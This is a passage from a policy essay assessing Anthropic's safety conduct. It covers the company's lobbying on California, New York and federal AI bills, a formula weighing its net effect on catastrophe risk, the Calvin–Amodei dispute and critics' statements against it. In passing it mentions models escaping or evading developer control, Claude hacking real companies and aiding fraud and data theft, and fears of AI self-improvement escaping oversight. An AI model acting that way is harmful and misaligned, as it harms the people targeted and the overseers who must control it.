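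Irving thinks the decision to resume would be difficult, because the company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals were really responding, and companies do not usually act on such evidence. For example, a rival could slow down a little, or announce a pause and define it loosely.

Anthropic's delay to pretraining resembles a small version of this plan, except that Amodei has tied its length to the company's progress on safety, not to what rivals do. Investors did not seem alarmed. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a Reuters report that the shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and the market might react differently to a year's delay, but the rise does not support the fear that shareholders will punish any hesitation. Anthropic could use the weeks until January to tell OpenAI and Google what they would have to do for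 it to wait longer.

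## Lobbying on AI laws

Anthropic gave up its pause commitment mainly because it thought careless rivals would overtake it. A law could solve that problem by making every frontier developer stop at the same point. If the company believes its own argument, it should lobby hard for such a law and accept that the law will sometimes stop Anthropic.

Disclosure rules alone would not do this, because a developer that has told the public about a danger can still lose customers if it waits and its rivals don't. For this purpose, the most important parts of each bill are those that would let a government hold back a dangerous model before it does harm.

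### California's SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, hire outside auditors every year and report serious incidents within 72 hours. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable disasters. An early version would have created a state agency, the Frontier Model Division, to issue guidance, and would have let the state sue a developer over a poor safety plan before anyone was hurt.

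Anthropic objected to both the agency and the early lawsuits. In July 2024 it offered its support if legislators dropped the agency, punished companies mainly after a catastrophe, and let the quality of a company's safety plan affect how much it had to pay. Amodei later told KQED, in *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*, that the field was moving so fast that any precise tests required by law would soon be out of date.

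This is a fair argument against writing particular tests into law, and Anthropic's experience supports it, since the company had to relax the fixed testing rules in its RSP that October. The argument is weaker as a case against acting before harm occurs. A lawsuit after a catastrophe may come too late to help anyone, and no company could pay the damages for the worst outcomes Anthropic describes.

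Legislators made many of the changes. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) reports that the amended bill eliminated the Frontier Model Division and narrowed enforcement before harm occurs. Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. He still worried that another state agency, which could now set binding requirements for auditors, might bring back some of the early enforcement. But he added that these requirements, if done well, could give auditors well-defined standards.

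OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, so even with this lukewarm letter Anthropic was more supportive than its main competitors. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. KQED reports that he criticised its focus on the largest models, which Anthropic's amendments had not changed. Anthropic had helped to weaken a bill that was vetoed anyway, although it could not have known in July what Newsom would object to.

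### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, relies mainly on disclosure. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, report on new models at release, tell the state about critical safety incidents and protect certain whistleblowers. It doesn't require developers to get approval before releasing a model.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, before the legislature's final vote, and Newsom signed it that month. The company preferred a federal law but did not want to wait for one. It also wanted developers to disclose more about their tests. Anthropic wrote in its endorsement that regulators should be able to update the rules as the technology changed.

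By then, late amendments to the bill had reduced the number of people who qualified for whistleblower protection and weakened the safeguards, Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. According to the San Francisco Public Press, legislators also turned incident reporting from an early warning system into a record of past disasters. Blaming Anthropic for these amendments would be unfair without evidence that it asked for them, but it endorsed the bill in the same weeks and did not make its support conditional on reversing them.

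New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The original version would have required developers that spent more than $100 million on computing power for frontier models to write safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which makes it the closest of the three to SB 1047.

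Anthropic did not endorse that version. Jack Clark, the co-founder who led its policy work, said that the definitions were too broad, that 72 hours was too short, and that a company might not get a chance to correct a faulty safety plan before the state acted. He also warned that multimillion-dollar fines for minor technical violations were a real risk to smaller companies. Alex Bores, the bill's author in the State Assembly, replied that no small company spends $100 million on computing power for a model, and that courts usually keep the largest fines for severe violations. He added that financial firms already have 72 hours to report cyberattacks.

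Bores made the stronger argument about small companies. Clark's complaint about definitions was more reasonable, since a vague duty to report incidents can overwhelm officials with trivial reports. But a right to correct every fault before facing a penalty would also have let developers wait for the state to notice a problem before fixing it.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, after she and legislative leaders agreed to rewrite it along the lines of California's SB 53. Anthropic welcomed the result. The San Francisco Public Press reports that the rewrite removed the law's preventive power, and that the change to incident reporting consisted of just 12 lines copied from the California law. The rewrite came amid a multimillion-dollar lobbying campaign in New York and California.

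The company has also taken positions that most of its industry would not. When the US Senate was considering a ten-year ban on state AI laws in June 2025, Amodei argued publicly that ten years was far too long for such a fast-moving technology, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*, and asked for a national disclosure rule instead. The Senate dropped the ban. More recently, The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* described a dispute over a Massachusetts proposal that would make big developers hire independent evaluators every four months to assess catastrophic risks. Anthropic was apparently more favourable to it than its competitors.

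### The leaked federal draft

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The draft included much that safety advocates wanted. Independent evaluators would have regularly examined each frontier developer and its models for catastrophic risk. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) also praises the draft's provisions on company security, models that escape containment and automated AI research.

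The evaluators would have registered with the Commerce Department, but they could have certified themselves. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that developers could have paid them, provided the payment did not depend on the results. Companies also pay their financial auditors, but those auditors need a licence and have to follow common standards, and the draft had neither safeguard for evaluators. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome checks.

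An evaluator who found an imminent danger would have had 72 hours after finishing the assessment to tell the Commerce Department. To stop the model, the department would then have had to take these steps:

- Establish a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people.
- Show that the risk came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.
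- Petition a federal court with its own detailed case, separate from the evaluator's findings.
- Persuade the court, which would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator.

Courts often give weight to an agency's technical findings, so the last requirement would have made the department's task harder. The court also had to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry" and pointed out that it did not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model on the market.

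The draft relied heavily on preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), it would have overridden state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Hashim names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 among those laws. States would have kept their laws on child safety and civil rights. Anthropic had endorsed SB 53 thirteen months before proposing to replace it. The draft would probably also have overridden a rule like the one in Massachusetts.

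State legislatures and courts would also have lost the power to suspend a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that a court order against a dangerous model would probably be harder to get under the draft than under existing law. The Commerce Department could never have set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could have strengthened the rules. The draft provided for neither clear standards for auditors, which Amodei had seen in 2024 as a possible benefit of SB 1047, nor updates to the rules by regulators, which Anthropic had asked California to allow in 2025.

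Critics compared it with the FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. LawAI recounts that Obernolte had tried for months to find a Democrat who would accept preemption of state laws, and that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos helped persuade Trahan. The FRONTIER Act would also override state laws on frontier AI, but it would set standards and licensing requirements for evaluators and would not stop states from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

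### Anthropic's reply and Amodei's

Anthropic at first defended the draft. According to Bot Mutiny, a spokesperson told Politico that it represented proposals the company had been advocating since June, and called them "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on".

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, then gave a longer answer, which Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino wrote that congressional offices had asked what the company's ideas would look like as a bill, and that the draft did not include everything Anthropic wanted. He said some of the missing ideas, including Amodei's on pacing, were too new to put into legal language.

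He said Congress should override state safety laws only narrowly, and only in exchange for a very strong federal standard. Anthropic would revise the draft to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down its models. He defended court approval as a protection against abuse, but agreed that the bar must not be so high that nobody uses the power. He added that the damage thresholds came from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider them.

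Mowshowitz thought the answer on preemption was better than standing by the draft but still unacceptable, because the draft lacked a very strong federal standard. He also thought Cimino had missed the central problem. Cimino had compared the blocking procedure to how officials handle urgent workplace and chemical hazards. Mowshowitz answered that those hazards are limited, whereas a mistake with frontier AI might be irreversible. Even under workplace safety law, he noted, officials can obtain a temporary court order without first notifying the employer. He would let the government take a model down immediately and have the developer challenge the order in court.

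He also worried that the government's only source of information from inside the company would probably be an evaluator chosen by the developer. Yet the government would have to prove its case to a judge who would not have to defer to the evaluator's findings.

Anthropic had good reason to fear the abuse of a power like this. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force it to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, 2026). Mowshowitz calls the government's handling of this terrible and improvised. But Cimino wrote that the draft would leave export controls in place. If so, it would not have protected Anthropic from another forced withdrawal like the one in June, and would mainly have restricted the new, formal power, which is the one most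 likely to come with clear rules.

In early December, about seven weeks after the leak, Amodei said that he had not read the draft and that its preemption went too far. This is hard to reconcile with the spokesperson's description of the draft as company policy, though both may be true if Amodei had approved the ideas and left the text to his staff. His account does clear him of choosing the worst clauses himself. But Anthropic's chief executive had not read the bill it was asking Congress to consider, even though influence over governments is one of the company's main reasons for being at the frontier.

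The best guide to what Anthropic will now support is the essay that Amodei published on 30 November. It names five measures for federal legislation:

- Requirements to assess the risks of models.
- Testing and auditing.
- Embedded evaluators at every frontier developer.
- Speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.
- Controls on the pace of frontier AI in general.

The leaked draft already covered the first two in some form. The last two would do most to solve the problem Anthropic cited as its reason for abandoning the pause commitment, because they would slow its rivals as well. They are also the newest and the furthest from being law.

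### Whether Anthropic weakens safety laws

Across the three state bills and its federal draft, Anthropic has readily supported rules that make developers write and publish safety plans and report what goes wrong. But it has repeatedly tried to limit the power to punish or stop a developer before harm occurs. It opposed early lawsuits under SB 1047, wanted a chance to correct faults under the RAISE Act, and put a demanding court procedure into its federal draft.

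Much of this caution is defensible. Bad rules can outlast the technology they were written for, and a government that can stop any model may use that power against a company it dislikes, a risk Anthropic knows better than most. But Anthropic's own account of the danger makes prevention the most important part of a law, because lawsuits and fines can deal with ordinary accidents afterwards but not with an irreversible loss of control.

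The charge is much weaker if it means that the laws would be stronger if Anthropic had stayed out of politics. Without Anthropic, SB 1047 would have had even less industry support, and SB 53 would have lost an endorsement that helped counter the claim that no frontier developer could tolerate such a law. Anthropic's opposition to the ten-year freeze also helped protect the state laws that its own draft would later have overridden. Anthropic has usually been better than its competitors on legislation, but it has been less willing to let a government stop a model than its own arguments imply it should be.

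### Whether the rules would entrench it

David Sacks made the opposite accusation in October 2025, when he was still the White House's AI czar. Lee (2025) quotes him in *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target* as saying that Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Sacks also said the company was principally responsible for a frenzy of state regulation that was hurting start-ups. According to *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI*, a draft order leaked soon afterwards blamed similar people for inciting the laws in California and Colorado.

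The economic argument behind this charge is sound. Suppose obeying a law costs every developer $20 million a year. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.2% of it on compliance, while one with $100 million would spend 20%. A large company might welcome the law because it hurts smaller competitors more.

California and New York largely avoided this problem by exempting small developers. SB 53's heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, for which the same $20 million would be under 4% of revenue. A start-up that builds its product on someone else's model would usually have no duties. Sacks's complaint about start-ups therefore doesn't apply to the main laws Anthropic has supported.

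The complaint is stronger for developers that publish their models' weights. The Context's *Dario Rewrites the AI Policy Debate Around 'the Exponential'* (2026) argues that two proposals in Amodei's June policy essay, protecting model weights and requiring outside tests of the most powerful models, would together burden these publishers more than a rich frontier developer. Anthropic keeps its weights secret, so a duty to protect them would add little to what it already spends, while a strict version could make open publication impossible. Even if such a rule helps Anthropic, there is a safety reason for it, because nobody can recall a dangerous model once its weights are public.

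The leaked draft fits poorly with Sacks's charge that Anthropic wants to shut out competitors. A company with that aim would probably ask for expensive licences and demanding official standards. Anthropic's draft would instead have let evaluators certify themselves and compete on price, which would have kept costs down for everyone. Sacks's charge and the charge that Anthropic weakened regulation can't easily both explain the same clause, although a company could weaken the rules that threaten its own releases and support those that mainly hurt open models.

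In *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future* (Merchant, 2026), technology writer Brian Merchant argues that companies should not write their own laws at all, and calls the idea that the draft would really empower the government a bad joke. Congress needs technical advice from people who build these systems, and lobbyists in every industry offer draft text. But confidential advice is more dangerous, because other experts cannot point out what it leaves out. In this case, they found the main gaps within days of the leak.

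### Telling compromise from self-interest

Anthropic could defend the draft as a compromise, since a weaker law could do more good than a stronger one that fails to pass. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an administration that wants to remove regulations it considers burdensome and win an AI race with China. Cimino adds that some members of Congress will not vote for an AI law unless it also limits regulation.

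That explains preemption better than it explains the rest of the draft. Obernolte and Trahan had already agreed on a bill that would preempt state laws in exchange for licensing evaluators. Anthropic may have thought that the two sponsors could not win a majority for it. But if Anthropic gave up licensing to win votes, it should be able to name who asked for that. Mowshowitz adds that a company normally circulates a bill containing what it is asking for, so opening with weak terms invites an even weaker result.

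Records of the negotiations would be the most useful evidence, because they would show who asked for the "without deference" clause and the instruction to consider harm to the developer. If congressional offices asked for them, Anthropic was compromising. If Anthropic's lawyers wrote them before anyone had objected to a stronger version, the company was protecting itself. Anthropic could publish its drafts and its proposed amendments to other people's bills without revealing anything about how its models work.

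Anthropic's next draft could keep court review as a protection against political abuse but accept Mowshowitz's order of events, in which the government acts first and a judge reviews the decision within days. It could also let the Commerce Department license evaluators and have the court weigh the danger of leaving a model in use. These changes would give Anthropic less control over its own releases and little advantage over competitors. If Anthropic refused them even after Obernolte, Trahan and other lawmakers had offered to accept them, compromise would no longer be a plausible explanation.

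Amodei's proposed speed limits would restrict Anthropic's most valuable work, so campaigning for them would require a sacrifice that endorsing SB 53 did not. If Anthropic presses Congress for an enforceable limit while it is ahead, and keeps pressing when a bill has a real chance of passing, that will be good evidence that it wants the rules that follow from its own reasoning. The critics' explanation will be more convincing if Amodei only writes about the limits while the company's lobbyists concentrate on preemption and court procedure.

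## Whether being safer than rivals is enough

Congress has not passed the speed limits Amodei proposes, so Anthropic still defends itself mainly by comparing itself with competitors. In September 2026, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and accused the company of "gambling with our lives". Anthropic answered that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

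Coxon could have agreed that Anthropic was safer than its rivals and still resigned. Fortune (2026) reports that he thought neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. He said that OpenAI's staff had not fully taken in the stakes, and that Anthropic's staff had but were racing to build very powerful AI first because they believed no rival would be as responsible.

### The four premises

The belief Coxon described justifies Anthropic's work only if four things are true:

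1. Other companies will build powerful AI whatever Anthropic does.
2. Anthropic is safer than those companies.
3. Its presence changes which company leads, or how the others behave.
4. The good this does exceeds the risk Anthropic adds.

OpenAI, Google and xAI would clearly carry on if Anthropic closed, though partly because each expects the others to. Amodei's 12 September call for a slowdown was a small test of this. Grech (2026), in *Dario Is Right*, recounts that Sam Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed with Amodei within hours, and that President Trump called the whole premise a "sick conspiracy" two days later. At least in posts on X, the rival executives were more willing to slow down than Anthropic's argument assumes, while the president was less willing. Neither executive offered to go first, so the assumption that rivals would carry on survives for now, but a binding agreement would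 undo it.

Amodei also relies on the danger of a Chinese lead. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei has asserted the danger more than he has demonstrated it. Bauschard asks how a small advantage in AI models would become military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances matter too. He also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control AI if it became powerful enough to outweigh all of those. Amodei could reply that an authoritarian state could do great harm with AI long before it dominated anyone. That is true, but it is a better argument for keeping up with China than for building a large lead.

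The outside ratings support the claim that Anthropic is safer, though its lead is modest and it shares OpenAI's D+ for existential safety. A more serious doubt is that the ratings cover how the company behaves now, while the defence depends on it behaving well later, when its models are more dangerous and delay costs more. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment before it had ever forced the company to stop. Its defenders can point out that it accepted large losses over the Pentagon contract and during the months it held back Mythos. Anthropic is probably safer than its rivals, but nobody knows by how much.

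It is harder to judge whether Anthropic changes who leads. OpenAI roughly tied Anthropic's best model within about a week in November, which suggests that several companies could be in front when it matters most. A defender would answer that a small lead could grow quickly once AI systems do most of the research. There is better evidence that Anthropic affects how others behave. When it promised to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, Altman wrote within hours that "we will do the same". OpenAI had other reasons to want evaluators, but such a quick and specific reply suggests that Anthropic's promise at least affected the timing.

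The last premise is the most doubtful. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. This measures one company's pace, and the whole field would not slow by the same amount if Anthropic disappeared. But the finding makes it harder to treat the added risk as minor.

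### A small model of the argument

A formula can show how the premises fit together. Let R be the chance of catastrophe if a rival leads when AI becomes dangerous enough to cause one, and r the chance if Anthropic leads. Let q be the chance that Anthropic's presence decides which of them leads.

Without Anthropic, the risk is R. With it, the risk is r with probability q, and otherwise it is still R. The average is R − q(R − r), so having Anthropic in the race removes q(R − r). Let b be the further risk it removes by making rivals more careful, and a the risk it adds by accelerating the field. Then:

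Net benefit = q(R − r) + b − a

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose R is 20%, r is 15%, q is 0.3 and Anthropic has no influence on its rivals. Its presence then removes 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 percentage points of risk. If it adds more than 1.5 points by speeding up the race, the world would be safer without it. If r is 19% instead, Anthropic removes only 0.3 points, and a much smaller acceleration cancels the benefit.

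Even these small differences matter. If the catastrophe killed everyone, lowering the risk by 1.5 points would save about 120 million lives on average (1.5% of 8 billion). But the total risk would still be 18.5%, far above the limit Stuart Russell proposes.

The formula also helps explain why people who agree on the facts about Anthropic disagree about the company. Mowshowitz thinks the verdict depends on how hard AI safety is. If it is difficult but within reach of Anthropic's methods, he thinks the company looks great, because good operations and real concern about safety could be enough. If it is much harder than that, he writes, "things look rather grim for everyone". The table illustrates this with invented numbers, again with q at 0.3 and no acceleration or influence on rivals.

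| How hard alignment is | Risk if a rival leads (R) | Risk if Anthropic leads (r) | Risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2% | 1% | 0.3 points |
| Hard but solvable | 20% | 5% | 4.5 points |
| Beyond current methods | 95% | 94% | 0.3 points |

A careful leader makes little difference if making AI safe is easy, because almost any developer would succeed, or if it is extremely hard, because almost every developer would fail. Nearly all of Anthropic's value comes from the scenarios in between.

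The defence works even if nobody is sure which case is real. Someone who gave the three cases odds of 20%, 40% and 40% would expect Anthropic to remove about 2 percentage points of risk (0.06 + 1.8 + 0.12), nine tenths of it from the middle case. This is a reasonable argument for the company. But an extra year of research would also help most in the middle case, so acceleration probably does a lot of harm there. In the worst case, governments would need time to stop everyone, and a faster race would give them less time.

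Amodei would object to treating these risks as fixed. He rejects the idea that AI development is a throw of "grim cosmic dice" and argues that careful choices can make the danger very small, though never zero. In the formula, he thinks r could be close to zero while a careless rival's risk stayed high. If he is right, the benefit is large. But his claim depends on how hard alignment is, and Anthropic's own staff disagree about that.

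The formula leaves out some harms. It treats Anthropic as harmless when another company leads, although an accident at the second-best company could be just as bad. It also assumes that rivals would be no more careful if Anthropic had never existed. Coxon's comparison of the two companies' staff suggests that people who take the danger seriously have gathered at Anthropic. Some of them would otherwise be at OpenAI or Google.

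Suppose their absence raised the rival's risk from 18% to 20%. With r at 15% and q at 0.3, the total risk would be 0.3 × 15 + 0.7 × 20 = 18.5%, slightly higher than the 18% without Anthropic. The founders could fairly answer that they had already tried working inside OpenAI. That makes a large loss of influence less likely, but it is weak evidence about how much influence the thousands of people Anthropic has hired since might have had at a rival.

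Anthropic also faces a practical difficulty because competing harder raises both its chance of leading and the speed of the race. Suppose another large purchase of chips would raise q, its chance of leading, from 0.30 to 0.32. If its rival's risk is 5 points higher than its own, that change removes only 0.1 points of risk. The purchase therefore reduces overall risk only if it adds less than 0.1 points by making everyone hurry. A person could be glad that Anthropic exists and still oppose its next big investment for this reason.

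### Calvin's list and Amodei's list

Nathan Calvin and Amodei had the most direct public argument about this in October 2026. On 19 October Calvin criticised Anthropic's answer to the backlash over its leaked AI bill, asked in effect what kind of company Anthropic was, and listed nine things it had done. Amodei replied on X two days later, and according to Constantin his post had more than 800,000 views within hours.

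| Calvin's complaint | Amodei's answer |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a team designing its own chips | Ordinary business that predates his call for a slower pace |
| It has made deals for $500 billion of computing power | The same |
| Claude "leads" 26% of its AI development tasks | The same |
| It spends heavily on computing to speed up AI research | The same |
| Version 3 of the RSP dropped the commitment to slow or stop unilaterally | The company needed the flexibility |
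| It wrote a weaker compliance framework with no binding rules on models it uses internally | The same |
| It told Congress that a misconfiguration best explained Claude's hacking | The company could have handled this better |
| It said "you can't do safety from second place" | The same |
| Its draft bill would override state laws and make dangerous models hard to block | The same |

Amodei took responsibility for the last three. Mowshowitz thinks Amodei still did not consider it obviously wrong to make that many errors, since a company that never made any would probably be too cautious. That argument is fair for a careless remark but less convincing for a letter to Congress about AI models breaking into real companies, because officials may have acted on the letter.

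His answer on spending is also incomplete. Calvin's complaint was partly that Anthropic behaves like an ordinary AI company, so calling the spending ordinary nearly concedes the point. Anthropic had made a commitment before September, which explains why it did not cancel it the next day, but not how the scale of its spending is compatible with wanting everyone to slow down.

The separate compliance framework deserves more attention. California's law requires developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If Anthropic keeps its rules on internal models only in the RSP, it can change them without breaking the law. This gap matters because a company's internal models include the ones that do its AI research. Anthropic may well need room to revise its methods, but it could have kept some firm rules for internal models in the compliance framework.

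Amodei then gave nine decisions of his own. He argued that each had cost Anthropic commercially and that together they far outweighed Calvin's list.

| Amodei's costly choice | The danger it mainly addresses |
|---|---|
| Supporting SB 53 and other state laws | Misuse and loss of control |
| Very strict biological safeguards | Misuse |
| Delaying the general release of Mythos | Misuse |
| Publishing *Policy on the AI Exponential*, his proposals for regulation | Misuse and loss of control |
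| Refusing the Pentagon unrestricted use | Misuse by a government |
| Supporting controls on chip exports | A hostile state's use of AI, and pressure from Chinese rivals |
| Refusing to sell to companies based in China | The same |
| Publishing long risk reports and descriptions of its models | Misuse and loss of control |
| Putting about 5% of its stock into a public benefit fund | Neither directly |

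Some of these were expensive. The stock in the fund was worth about $70 billion at the offering price. Amodei said that biologists joke about how strict Claude's safeguards are, and that rivals sometimes use that strictness to win customers. He added that Anthropic had seen and blocked possible attempts to use its models for biological weapons. He also said the company had argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one that passed. Mowshowitz also points out that OpenAI has stopped supporting export controls, which Amodei did not mention.

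But five of the nine choices mainly concern what people or governments might do with AI. None involved Anthropic slowing its own research because it might lose control of a system. The delay to its next round of pretraining, which he announced in November, would have been a better example, but it came after this exchange. The list is strong evidence that Anthropic will give up money to prevent misuse, but much weaker evidence about how it would handle recursive self-improvement, the risk that many of its critics fear most.

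The two lists mostly concern different parts of the formula, so both men could be right about everything on them. The decisions on Amodei's list suggest that Anthropic is more careful than its rivals and sometimes influences them, which supports a lower r and a higher b. Calvin's first four complaints are about acceleration (a). The total cost to Anthropic of its good decisions doesn't settle the matter, because a $10 billion sacrifice might remove very little risk and an inexpensive change to a training schedule might remove a lot.

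### The MisAnthropic Statement

Four weeks later, critics turned from Anthropic's individual decisions to its reputation as a whole. On 18 November, the day before the company's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit, published the three-sentence *MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories say Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". They also accuse it of using its safety branding to court investors, employees and the public while weakening its pledges and lobbying for self-serving regulation. They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and that people must reject its attempt to amass power.

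About 430 people had signed by the evening of the listing (Frank, 2026, *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart*). Five days later, more than 1,000 had signed (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*).

The signatories include the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics, the novelist Joanne Harris and a former prime minister of Nepal. Nate Soares of MIRI signed, and so did Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Dan Hendrycks, who runs CAIS, told Constantin (*'Not a safe AI company'*, 2026) that the signatories "disagree on almost everything" but all saw the danger in a company that thinks its own dominance is good for the world.

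Such breadth is good evidence that distrust of Anthropic extends well beyond people who fear extinction, but weak evidence for any particular charge, because the wording fits opposite complaints. A campaigner for stricter rules can take "self-serving regulation" to mean Anthropic's leaked bill, while an advocate of open models can take it to mean rules that would burden Anthropic's competitors.

Some signatories also have commercial interests, though most are academics, writers or campaigners who do not. Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, whose business depends on openly available models. Igor Babuschkin runs an AI company and co-founded xAI, which failed the AI Safety Index. These interests don't make them wrong, but they are a reason to treat a competitor's complaint about Anthropic's power a little more cautiously than a mathematician's.

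The charge about recursive self-improvement is well supported. The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) contrasts years of warnings with what Anthropic has told investors. In 2023 a leaked pitch described plans for an algorithm that would let AI teach itself. In the October 2026 filing, Anthropic disclosed that Claude writes more than 90% of its own code and warned that the company "may imminently meet" the RSP's definition of a dramatic acceleration caused by AI. Anthropic could reply that a securities filing has to disclose this kind of risk, and that the company wants legal limits on full self-improvement. Those are good answers to a charge of concealment, but they do not address the charge that Anthropic is building what it warns against.

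The signatories are less accurate when they write that Anthropic "quietly" weakened its safety pledges. Anthropic dropped the pause commitment openly, and "quietly" is a much better description of the wider escape clause of October 2024.

Anthropic does not seem to have replied to the statement directly. Its nearest answer came after Coxon resigned in September, when it said it had always been open about the benefits and risks of AI. According to City AM, the company also pointed to its tests for dangerous capabilities and to the RSP, which it described as a policy that sets out when to slow development. By then the policy's promises to delay depended largely on what competitors did, so that description probably made them sound firmer than they were.

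### Why Tegmark could sign

Max Tegmark signed the statement while chairing the Future of Life Institute, whose index has ranked Anthropic first four times. A company can rank first without being safe, because the ranking compares companies with one another, while "not a safe AI company" is a judgement against a fixed standard. The index also grades companies, and Anthropic received a D+ for existential safety, the domain closest to the statement's main subject. Outside reviewers set the grades, so the ranking was not Tegmark's personal verdict.

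Tegmark went further than the statement when he wrote, in the institute's announcement, that Anthropic was "the most guilty of all the AI companies" on recursive self-improvement. The index doesn't support this comparison, since Anthropic and OpenAI received the same mark for existential safety and the other companies did no better. His reasons are that Anthropic drives the race and boasts to investors about its advantage while warning everyone else of extinction. So he may be blaming it for hypocrisy as much as for danger, and a hypocritical company can still be safer than a frank but careless one.

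The institute's announcement also quotes a different ending, which called for people to "curb Anthropic's political influence". That demand is not in the published statement and may come from an earlier draft. A wide coalition would have found that ending harder to sign, because some members want governments to listen to companies that warn about AI.

### Whether the safety brand does harm

Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US and signed the statement, is often asked why she attacks Anthropic when there are worse AI companies. In *Anthropic delenda est*, she answers that Anthropic does the same harm as the others by trying to build superintelligence, and a further harm of its own by making the project look safe. She thinks nobody should build superintelligence without a scientific consensus that it is safe and public consent. In her view, Anthropic has popularised the idea that careful people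 can go ahead without either.

If she is right, the formula above should also include how trust in Anthropic affects the chance that governments will stop every developer. Suppose a stop would cut the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 2%. If trust in Anthropic makes a stop 10 percentage points less likely, it adds 0.10 × 18 = 1.8 points of risk. That would outweigh the 1.5 points that Anthropic removed in the first example, even if Anthropic did not speed up the race at all. These numbers are invented too, but they show that a reputation for safety could do more harm than a faster model.

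The obvious reply is that few companies have done more to frighten people about their own product. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, wrote in 2026 that he puts the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade above 10%. The Future of Life Institute quotes him in its case against the company. Anthropic's warnings may therefore make a stop more likely, because campaigners would have a weaker case without them.

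But people also learn from what experts do. If experts who say they fear extinction keep building the next model, a senator could reasonably conclude that they don't quite mean it, or that they have the problem under control. So the brand could either help or hinder a stop. A survey could test this by telling some people about Anthropic's warnings, others about its safety work, and others about both, then asking whether they support a ban. Until someone runs such a survey, Elmore's argument is plausible but unproven.

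Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, says that since its first safety policy Anthropic has focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on harm from existing chatbots. Claude has helped people commit fraud, attempt to write malware and steal data from the Mexican government. Khlaaf calls the company's safety image a "veneer". Her complaint has some merit, because people who hear "safe" may think of ordinary errors and scams. But the AI Safety Index gave Anthropic a B- for current harms, a higher grade than OpenAI or Google DeepMind received, so Anthropic does not clearly neglect these harms more than its rivals do.

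### The non-disparagement agreements

A reputation for safety depends partly on what former employees are free to say. Until 2024, Anthropic's standard severance agreements barred signatories from criticising the company, and some also barred them from revealing this restriction. OpenAI had caused a scandal that May with similar terms, under which departing staff risked losing their vested shares.

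Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, responded publicly that summer after critics raised the issue on LessWrong. He said Anthropic had never tied such terms to vested shares, was removing them from its standard agreements, and would not enforce the old ones against people with safety concerns. He also said some agreements had been unclear about whether people could disclose them. At least one former employee disputed this, saying his agreement had explicitly forbidden him to mention it.

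Anthropic's terms were less coercive than OpenAI's, since nobody stood to lose shares they had already earned, and Anthropic dropped the terms within weeks of the scandal. But a company that asks outsiders to trust it because its staff care about safety should not have paid some of those staff to keep quiet. It also seems to have reconsidered only when a competitor was in trouble for something similar.

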